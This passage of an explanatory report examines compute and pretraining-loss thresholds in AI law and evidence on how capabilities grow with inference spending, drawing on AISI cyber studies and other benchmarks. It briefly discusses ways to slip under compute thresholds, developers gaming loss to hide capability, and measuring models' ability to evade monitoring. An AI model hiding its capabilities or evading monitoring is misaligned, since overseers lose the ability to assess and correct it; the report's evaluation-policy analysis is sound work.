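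New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them, meaning trained on their outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act should therefore also count a developer's own fine-tuning once it takes effect in January 2027.

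The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The count includes operations used before release for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it may end up with a substantially different one, so modifications by outsiders need a separate rule. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the outsider becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. If the outsider doesn't know the original figure, the cutoff is one third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would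 instead have set fixed cutoffs, treating a fine-tuned covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The one-third rule determines who is legally responsible for a model, but it would be a poor estimate of what an attacker can achieve by fine-tuning. Suppose the original training cost $60 million. At the same price per operation, an outsider could spend nearly $20 million on fine-tuning without becoming a provider. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to consider what such a model could do after only $600,000 of fine-tuning. A group tuning a model for one dangerous skill would probably stay well below the one-third threshold. The original provider therefore has to anticipate such tuning in its own tests, as the Code's clause on misuse actors requires.

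### Why laws use training compute, and what it misses

Legislators chose training compute as a trigger because it lets them decide which models need scrutiny before anyone has elicited the models' capabilities. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and an evaluator's skill doesn't affect it. Caputo (2025) adds that large training runs need scarce computation and energy, so regulators can see which companies are scaling up. Regulators can also roughly predict the resulting capabilities from scaling laws, the observed relationships between training resources and model performance.

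Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined ways to get a more capable model without crossing such a threshold. They focused on the AI Act and on a 2023 US executive order with a 10^26 line, which President Trump has since revoked. The gaps they found fall into four groups:

- **Fine-tuning.** A developer could keep the original run just below the line and add more training afterwards. The executive order left it unclear whether the extra training counted. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute.
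- **Reuse of an existing model.** With distillation and related methods, a new model learns from an older one and may need only a tenth of the computation. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then match one that would otherwise have needed 10^26.
- **Model expansion.** A developer can enlarge a trained model and continue training it instead of starting again, which saves 20–76% of the computation. At the upper end, 2.4 × 10^25 operations would do the work of 10^26.
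- **Inference.** Running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training. For mathematics and coding, an inference increase of 100,000 to a million times corresponds to a training saving of 1,000 to 10,000 times.

These figures are rough, because they come mostly from experiments designed for other purposes. The 15% cut-off also reflects when fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain in general performance. Pistillo and Villalobos give examples of fine-tuned models that improved on test tasks with less than 10% of the original compute, so a model could gain a narrow dangerous skill without reaching the cut-off.

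California has closed the fine-tuning gap for a developer's own models. Inference is much harder to include, because training compute is fixed by the time of release, whereas users choose an inference budget for each task afterwards. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for inference when calculating thresholds, but a regulator would first have to decide whose inference budget to use. It could assume the longest run the developer sells, for example, but someone with stolen weights could run the model for longer. The regulator would face the same choice of b* as a company writing a capability threshold.

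A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models trained with more than 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and none with more than 10^26. The EU Code's drafters expected its systemic-risk duties to apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon be unsuitable for that purpose.

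The higher American line, 10^26 operations, has the opposite problem, because some models below it have advanced the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 still used fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the disclosure to chief science officer Jared Kaplan, while 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) attributes it to chief architect Sam McCandlish.

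These models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model unless SB 53's broader count of later training pushes their total training compute over the threshold. They may still be more capable than larger models from a few years earlier. Anthropic tests its models under its own policy, but the law would not require a less careful company with equally efficient methods to do the same.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

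A measure of what training achieved would avoid this problem, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and perplexity is e^L. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2.

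Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, but did not know which ones.

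Loss has an advantage over training compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. It is also much less vulnerable to under-elicitation, because evaluators can measure it without a scaffold, clever prompt or long run. OpenAI's figures suggest that it can reveal sudden changes too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, and OpenAI acknowledged that there was little of it, so the exact speed-up is uncertain.

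But pretraining loss measures the model before reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, he attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit on loss could have allowed all of that progress.

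Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index he used. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributed much of the gain to reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

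Pretraining loss doesn't reflect inference spending either. It is the same whether someone later spends ten cents or $200,000 running the model, so in the earlier notation a limit on loss constrains neither b nor a. Such a limit therefore can't be used to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold under either the any-cost rule or the realistic-cost rule.

A common limit would also need a common way to measure loss. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 1,300 has 0.77. Developers could largely fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters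 and using a shared set of test texts.

Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Kaplan warns that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains the letter. They suggest that auditors inspect the training data and algorithms, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the company has hidden. This further training would be a form of elicitation, so someone would again have to decide how much to spend on it.

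Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as one part of a wider slowdown, because they think it would delay progress even if developers kept improving their models by other means. Kaplan is more worried about those other means. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. He would track loss alongside a finished model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Evaluators have to elicit a model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, so those results would again depend on the inference budget and the amount of tuning.

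## How performance rises with inference spending

The choice between the any-cost and realistic-cost rules matters most when a model keeps improving as spending rises well past what a realistic attacker would pay. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published several studies of this in 2026. On its cybersecurity tasks, success rates rose by about the same amount each time testers doubled the token budget, and were still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt. On a set of medical questions, scores levelled off before 16,000 tokens.

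These token counts include what the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent rereads its history at every step, so a run of 50 million tokens contains far less than 50 million tokens of new text. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average.

### One long attempt or many separate ones

A large inference budget can go toward one longer attempt (serial spending) or several separate attempts that share no information (parallel spending).

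When the spending goes on parallel attempts, the chance of at least one success follows the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where k is the number of attempts and p is the probability that each one succeeds. Later attempts add much less than early ones. If p is 2%, it takes 35 attempts to reach a 50% chance, 100 to reach 87% and 114 to reach 90%.

The formula works for a single task but gives too high a figure when applied to a benchmark average. Suppose a model succeeds 4% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is 2%, and applying the formula to that average gives 87% of tasks solved after 100 attempts at each. The model would actually solve about 49%, and further attempts could not raise this above 50%.

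The benefit also disappears if nobody can recognise the successful attempt, since picking one of 100 answers at random brings the chance of success back to 2%. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) studied repeated sampling on a large scale. According to the summary in *BatchParScale* (2026), more samples helped especially in domains with reliable automatic verification.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much scores depend on picking the right answer from a model's submissions. In their runs without feedback, they gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on medical questions, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some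 benchmarks.

### A roughly equal gain for each doubling

In March 2026, AISI and the AI security company Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. As AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both condensed the model's history so that it could keep working. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This is a log-linear relationship:

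S(b) ≈ S(b₀) + g × log₂(b / b₀)

where S is the success rate, b₀ is a starting budget and g is the gain per doubling.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so g, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Each further gain of the same size takes far more tokens than the last, but the formula has no budget at which the gains stop.

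A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the straight line has to bend eventually. *EdgeBench* (2026) derives an S-shaped curve in which progress x, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows

dx / d(log t) = (γ/h) × x(1 − x)

where t is the time an agent spends on the task and γ/h sets the steepness. The curve is nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. The derivation assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching an agent must do, so the difficulty it can reach grows with the logarithm of time. Where difficulty doesn't increase in this way, a different curve may fit better.

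A smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual tasks. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues analysed two agent evaluations task by task and found that the number of tokens a model needs to succeed on a given task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. The model is therefore unlikely to succeed on that task below a certain token budget and likely to succeed not far above it. The average rises smoothly because that budget differs from task to task.

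Serial and parallel spending also differ in how steeply success rises with the budget. In parallel spending, if attempts are independent and each has a small chance p of succeeding, raising the overall chance of success from 10% to 90% always takes about 22 times as many attempts. The rise is steeper in serial spending, where a single attempt runs longer. A capability threshold usually describes one dangerous act, and a benchmark average may be a poor guide to how success at that act depends on the budget. A modest increase in b* could make little difference, or it could take the model from almost certain failure to probable success.

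### AISI's cyber tasks and ranges

Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's March study only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have counted these tasks as beyond the models. The version of the task suite that McFadyen and colleagues used has 71 short exercises in which a model must find a hidden string of text, so 8% would be about six tasks. AISI says its samples were large enough to show that larger budgets help but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

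On this suite, McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The test for improvement was lenient, requiring only that scores rise by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to complete a long chain of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with seven. Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget and did not level off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

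That 59% must be a relative gain. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on the corporate range with 10 million tokens, so a 59% relative gain would bring it to about 15.6. A gain of 59 percentage points would add about 19 steps and bring the average to about 29, but the best single run completed only 22.

Step counts overstate how close the models came to finishing. The best run completed 69% of the steps, but AISI estimated that these steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. Later models went further, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete both ranges. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that no model completed the corporate range with a budget below 30 million tokens. It puts the human time at roughly 20 hours, not 14.

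AISI notes that the person running the model needs no particular technical skill to get these gains. Someone with money but little expertise could therefore get them, which matters for thresholds that concern novices.

### Five public benchmarks

The June 2026 paper by McFadyen and colleagues extends the measurements beyond cybersecurity. The authors tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks:

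- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks carried out through a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 software engineering problems
- FrontierMath, with 12 advanced mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 100 expert questions from many disciplines
- HealthBench, with 100 hard medical conversations graded against physicians' criteria

Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback and five without, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. All the models used the same simple scaffold, so a better one might have improved their performance with the same number of tokens.

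The paper compares scores at the largest budgets normally used in published evaluations with scores at its own limits. Some of the normal budgets are estimates, because 42 of the 61 sources checked gave no token limit. The table also converts each gain to a rate per tenfold increase in tokens, since the budgets rose by very different multiples. The last column compares one long attempt with ten attempts that share the same total budget, and counts the ten as a success if any of them works.

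| Benchmark | Budget increase | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | One attempt → ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 | 66% → 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 | 67% → 70% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 | 63% → 65% |
| HLE | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 | 42% → 61% |
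| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 | 50% → 78% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only 37%. TerminalBench scores were rising about as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit.

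AISI's July post reports a larger effect from a lower starting point. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and raising it to HLE's limit of 5 million tokens improved performance there by about 22%. AISI doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. The June figures suggest relative gains, because the average HLE score rose by only 11.9 points from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. If the software figure is relative too, scores rose by about 13 points, from roughly 53% to 66%.

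The table's last column shows that how a budget is spent can matter as much as its size. Ten shorter attempts beat one long one by 19 points on HLE and 28 on HealthBench, though only for someone who can recognise the best answer. On the other three benchmarks, where a model works with tools over many steps, the gain was only three to six points. Splitting the budget helped there only near the maximum, because short attempts often ended before the model had made much progress.

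In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that checking and refining one solution beat making separate attempts in parallel at every token budget. Combining the two methods did better still. The largest runs had 16 parallel threads, each with 16 rounds of refinement, and used up to 7.6 million tokens per problem. Parallel attempts had the advantage of finishing sooner.

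The gain from extra attempts can also depend heavily on feedback. On HLE, resubmitting added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it didn't. A threshold that sets b* at 5 million tokens therefore also has to specify whether the attacker can make separate attempts and whether the attacker would know when one had worked.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

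Scores rise with the budget partly because some tasks take more work. In its July post, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested model used to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, though with a lot of variation.

AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens depend on human time in this way, then

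tokens = c × (human time)^e

where c is a constant and e is the exponent. With e = 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With e = 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. This rule doesn't match the exponent. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so a thousandfold rise in tokens implies an exponent of about 1.7. The same rise from an hour to a 40-hour week implies about 1.9.

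The direction of the regression might explain part of the gap. AISI doesn't specify which variable it regressed on which. Its chart plots tokens against human time, and its post describes tokens as rising in proportion to time, so the most natural reading is that tokens rise with human time to the power of 0.7. If AISI instead predicted human time from tokens, an exponent of 0.7 would mean that tokens rise with human time to the power of about 1.4. The table shows what each reading implies if a one-minute task uses 5,000 tokens.

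| Reading | One hour | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens rise with time to the power 0.7 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| Tokens rise with time to the power 1.0 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| Time rises with tokens to the power 0.7 | 1.7 million | 340 million |
| AISI's rule of thumb | Millions | Billions |

The reversed reading comes much closer to the rule of thumb but is still too low for a week's work. Reversing a regression like this is only approximate when the data are widely scattered. The fitted exponent may also be too low, because errors in the estimates of human time flatten the fitted line. Token limits flatten it too, since tasks that need more tokens than the limit never appear in the data as solved.

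AISI's largest tasks suggest that the number of tokens needed lies between the fitted line and the rule of thumb. The corporate cyber range takes an expert 14 to 20 hours and needed at least 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 to 2 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a 40-hour week of human work would take 60 to 90 million tokens. It would be safer to budget for tens or hundreds of millions of tokens than to rely on either of AISI's formulas.

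*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that using more compute on larger tasks shouldn't really count as inference scaling. A larger task takes a person more hours and a model more tokens, so the model's cost as a fraction of the human cost stays the same. True inference scaling means spending more on the same task to make success more likely, and the returns from doing so eventually diminish. The distinction matters for thresholds because a fixed token limit per task would rule out long projects even if the model could do them for much less than a person would charge.

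METR (2026) expects that on most tasks today, a model's score will rise quickly at first as spending increases, then flatten more than a person's would. A model may therefore cost much less than a person for a mediocre result but more for an excellent one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR to test how far models can get on very long tasks. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program, read the documentation and try its own version on visible tests, but its final version must also pass hidden tests. In the original study, most attempts had a budget of 1 billion tokens, with different budgets for the largest programs. Epoch's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

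Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, which Epoch estimates would take a human engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The model's best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch considers this near-perfect, although Epoch's scoring requires passing all of them. In one of the largest tasks, a model worked for 19 days without human help. Opus 4.7 was the best model in June 2026, solving 56% of tasks.

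Models had probably seen some of MirrorCode's original programs during training, so memory may have helped. But they also rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation in Epoch AI's test, and failed on some that did. Heavy spending is also unusually effective on MirrorCode, because models can check their work against the visible tests without limit, and few real projects have such an exact specification.

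### Newer models can use larger budgets

Large token budgets used to improve performance less. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), most models stopped improving far below their token limits. They tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly added expense without improving results. As late as January 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* found that raising one model's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens on a set of cyber exercises had almost no benefit.

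In AISI's March study, both older and newer models did better on cyber tasks with larger inference budgets, but the newer ones gained more. AISI dates this change to around November 2025. With budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, the newer models solved tasks that no model had solved before.

McFadyen and colleagues looked at how steeply each model's scores rise once it starts to solve tasks. On the cyber exercises, newer models almost always had steeper curves than older ones. The rank correlation between steepness and release date was 0.94, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. The correlation was 0.6 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and weak or close to zero on SWE-Bench Pro, HLE and HealthBench.

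They also separated three kinds of improvement. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts, reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs. On cyber tasks of average difficulty, the newest model's reach was about 49 percentage points higher than the oldest model's. Its reliability was about 22 points higher, and it used about a quarter as many output tokens per solved task. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, reliability on five, and efficiency on all but FrontierMath and HLE.

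Under the realistic-cost rule, a more efficient model may bring a dangerous task within b* without gaining any new abilities, because it does the same task for less. Greater reach lets a model do new tasks, sometimes only at budgets well above those that evaluators normally use. An evaluator who keeps last year's token limit may therefore underestimate a new model by more than they underestimated its predecessor. AISI's estimate of one model's time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the limit increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

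Studies disagree on whether newer models have steeper curves. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance eventually levels off for models from every release period. MIRI and AISI agree that newer models can make use of larger token budgets. MIRI found no consistent trend in the gain per token, while AISI reports that newer models gain more from each extra token, though its results show this on only about half the benchmarks. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so retesting only overall performance can miss changes in particular skills.

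### Where more tokens do little

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. The models had no tools on this benchmark and nothing to test an answer against. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its work, for example by running code, and least where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable.

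McFadyen and colleagues note other possible explanations: the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the automated grader may have stopped distinguishing good answers from better ones, or the scaffold may have been unsuitable. HealthBench scores also improved when models could submit more than one answer, with nearly all of the gain coming by the third submission.

In many runs, the model left most of its budget unused. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. The researchers stopped runs at that point, which saved money on what looked like fruitless repetition. A determined user could instead restart the model, give it a hint or ask it to try a specific new approach. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) deals with a similar problem by resuming the session whenever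 an agent stops before using its 100 million tokens.

Even within cybersecurity, extra spending helps with some kinds of work more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared an offensive benchmark, Cybench, with a defensive one, BOTS v1. Success on Cybench rose with spending. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with fewer tokens than some weaker models, and larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement. If this pattern holds more widely, cheaper inference would help attackers more than defenders, but two benchmarks are too few to establish that.

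None of these studies tested tasks related to biological or chemical weapons, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The results on medicine and expert knowledge differ. Results on HealthBench suggest that a larger budget would add little where a model can't check its answers. HLE also gives models no tools, yet scores rose by about 8 points when the budget was raised beyond the usual level, even without feedback. A developer therefore can't assume that a low score on a biology test would stay low with more tokens, and would have to measure how scores on that test change with the budget.

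## Estimating performance at budgets that were not tested

An evaluator who applies the any-cost rule has to make a claim about performance at budgets that nobody has tested. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each, so five attempts at each of its 71 short cyber exercises cost about $3,550. At the same price per token, a limit of 5 billion tokens could cost $355,000 per model, and the any-cost rule sets no limit. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get far less time with models before release than they used to. Evaluators therefore want to estimate high-budget performance from cheaper runs, and AISI lists how to do this as an open question.

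### Runs that hit the token limit

When a run hits its token limit, testers know that the model did not finish within the limit, but not whether it would have finished with more tokens. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical trials have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end, because researchers know only that they survived at least that long.

Scoring censored runs as failures distorts the results most for long tasks, because they need more tokens and a fixed limit cuts them off first. This makes the model's time horizon look shorter than it is. On its short cyber exercises, AISI estimated that the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

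AISI describes its method as a penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates. In a fit of this kind, the analyst picks a limit b and counts a run as a success only if the model finished within b tokens. The chance of success on a task that takes a person h minutes is then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β log₂ h))

where α sets the overall level and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The analyst chooses the α and β that best explain the results, with a penalty for extreme values. Without the penalty, the curve would become infinitely steep whenever a model solved every task below some length and none above it. Setting P to 80% gives the time horizon:

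log₂ h₈₀ = (α − ln 4) / β

Repeating the fit for different values of b shows how the horizon depends on the budget, up to the testers' limit. *Beyond Success Rate* also replays finished runs at lower budgets, and describes such comparisons as most credible when only the budget changes. Replaying cannot show what happens at higher budgets. In that study, DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from extra spending on the Cybench tasks, but the testers had set it a low limit, which left little extra spending to replay.

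The token limit also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, which would fall to about 2.9 months if the same 60% applied. A company that forecasts from low-budget results could therefore expect a model to reach a threshold much later than it does.

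In AISI's figures, a 20-fold increase in tokens lengthened the horizon sevenfold, so the horizon grew roughly as tokens to the power of 0.65. If that relationship held beyond the tested budgets, a 40-hour horizon would take about 250 million tokens.

AISI's exercises can't test this forecast, because the newest models solve nearly all of them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost 100% of the time on the longest exercises even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI said that without the limit it could no longer calculate time horizons reliably. Fitting a logistic curve to find the task length at which success drops to 80% requires some failures on long tasks. The 14-hour figure is therefore only a rough estimate, though the finding that larger budgets lengthen the horizon is much better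 supported.

### Why capped runs don't reveal a ceiling

An analyst can forecast performance above the token limit by treating censored runs, those cut off at the limit, as unfinished instead of failed. Let F(b) be the probability that a model finishes a task within b tokens. In standard survival analysis, a run cut off at limit c contributes a factor of 1 − F(c) to the likelihood, which is the probability that the model hasn't finished within c tokens. But this probability covers both runs that needed more tokens and runs that would never have succeeded.

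*Think More or Read More?* (2026) separates the two with the formula

F(b) = p_max × φ(b)

where p_max is the success rate with unlimited tokens and φ(b) rises from 0 to 1. One can read φ(b) as the probability that a solution fits within b tokens. The any-cost rule depends on p_max, which nobody observes, so the estimate depends on the shape that the analyst assumes for φ.

Even knowing the correct shape of φ may not help much in estimating performance at untested budgets. Suppose φ(b) = b/(b + m), where m is the median length of a solution. The table compares two hypothetical models.

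| Token budget | Model A: p_max = 100%, m = 4 million | Model B: p_max = 60%, m = 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 11% | 12% |
| 1 million | 20% | 20% |
| 2 million | 33% | 30% |
| 50 million | 93% | 58% |

An evaluator could not reliably distinguish these models using a hundred runs with a limit of 2 million tokens. But if the threshold were an 80% success rate, model A would cross it given enough tokens and model B never would.

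### Scaling past the budgets used in training

Knowing how a developer trained a model might help to locate the point where gains stop. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, distinguishes two kinds of model. Some benefit from more compute only up to the amount they used per task in training, while others keep improving beyond it, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation".

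Suppose a model used at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task during reinforcement learning. With compute extrapolation, it would keep improving when given a million tokens or even a billion. Without it, the model would gain nothing from a million tokens. Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 lacked compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

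Tillman measures compute extrapolation from a reference point, N, set so that 99% of the total training compute went to tasks that each used at most N operations. He doesn't use the largest amount of compute spent on any training task because a single huge task could raise that amount without teaching the model much. Suppose one task used 10^21 operations and the rest used 10^17 each. N would stay at 10^17 only if there were at least about a million of the smaller tasks, since the large one would otherwise take up more than 1% of the total.

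He then describes a model's compute extrapolation with a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with those predicted by the earlier part of the curve. If f is a curve fitted to the results below N, then at a larger budget x,

score(x) = f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)]

For example, suppose N is 1 million tokens and a model's score rises by 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens up to N, where it reaches 40%. Continuing the curve predicts 60% at 100 million tokens. If the model scores 50% there instead, its slope at that point is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. If further tokens add nothing, its ceiling is 100 times N, and its slope falls to 0.25 at 10 billion tokens, where the curve predicts 80%.

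Tillman concludes that compute extrapolation makes dangerous capabilities much harder to evaluate. Evaluators who knew N could test a model without it at N and learn roughly what longer runs would achieve, but for a model that has it they would also have to find the ceiling. Tillman suspects that many models have no absolute ceiling, or one between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times N. In the example, a million times N would be a trillion tokens, which would cost about $200,000 per attempt at AISI's price. Outsiders usually can't even estimate N, because they don't know how developers distribute training compute across tasks.

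Tillman expects the ceiling to vary by domain and to be higher where a model can easily recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. He also expects the slope to fall as budgets rise far above N.

*When Agents Slow Down* found a similar decline, although it measured gains across a range of budgets without reference to N. The study gave four agent systems between 100,000 and 100 million tokens and compared each system's results at different budgets using the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. A system that makes separate attempts and keeps the best one gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of eleven equally promising attempts is ten times as likely to be among the first ten as to be the last.

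Every system improved throughout the range, but the gains peaked early and then shrank. In the pooled results, all four systems were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget by the largest budgets. Forecasts based on the steepest part of the curve would have been too high. The results also suggest that users with very large budgets should eventually start new attempts instead of extending the old one, if they can recognise the best result.

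### Forecasting from many samples

Short attempts cost little to run, so evaluators can make many of them and try to forecast what would happen with far more. Counting successes is of limited use for this because dangerous answers can be too rare to appear in the sample. If a model produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries on average, 500 tries will produce none about 95% of the time.

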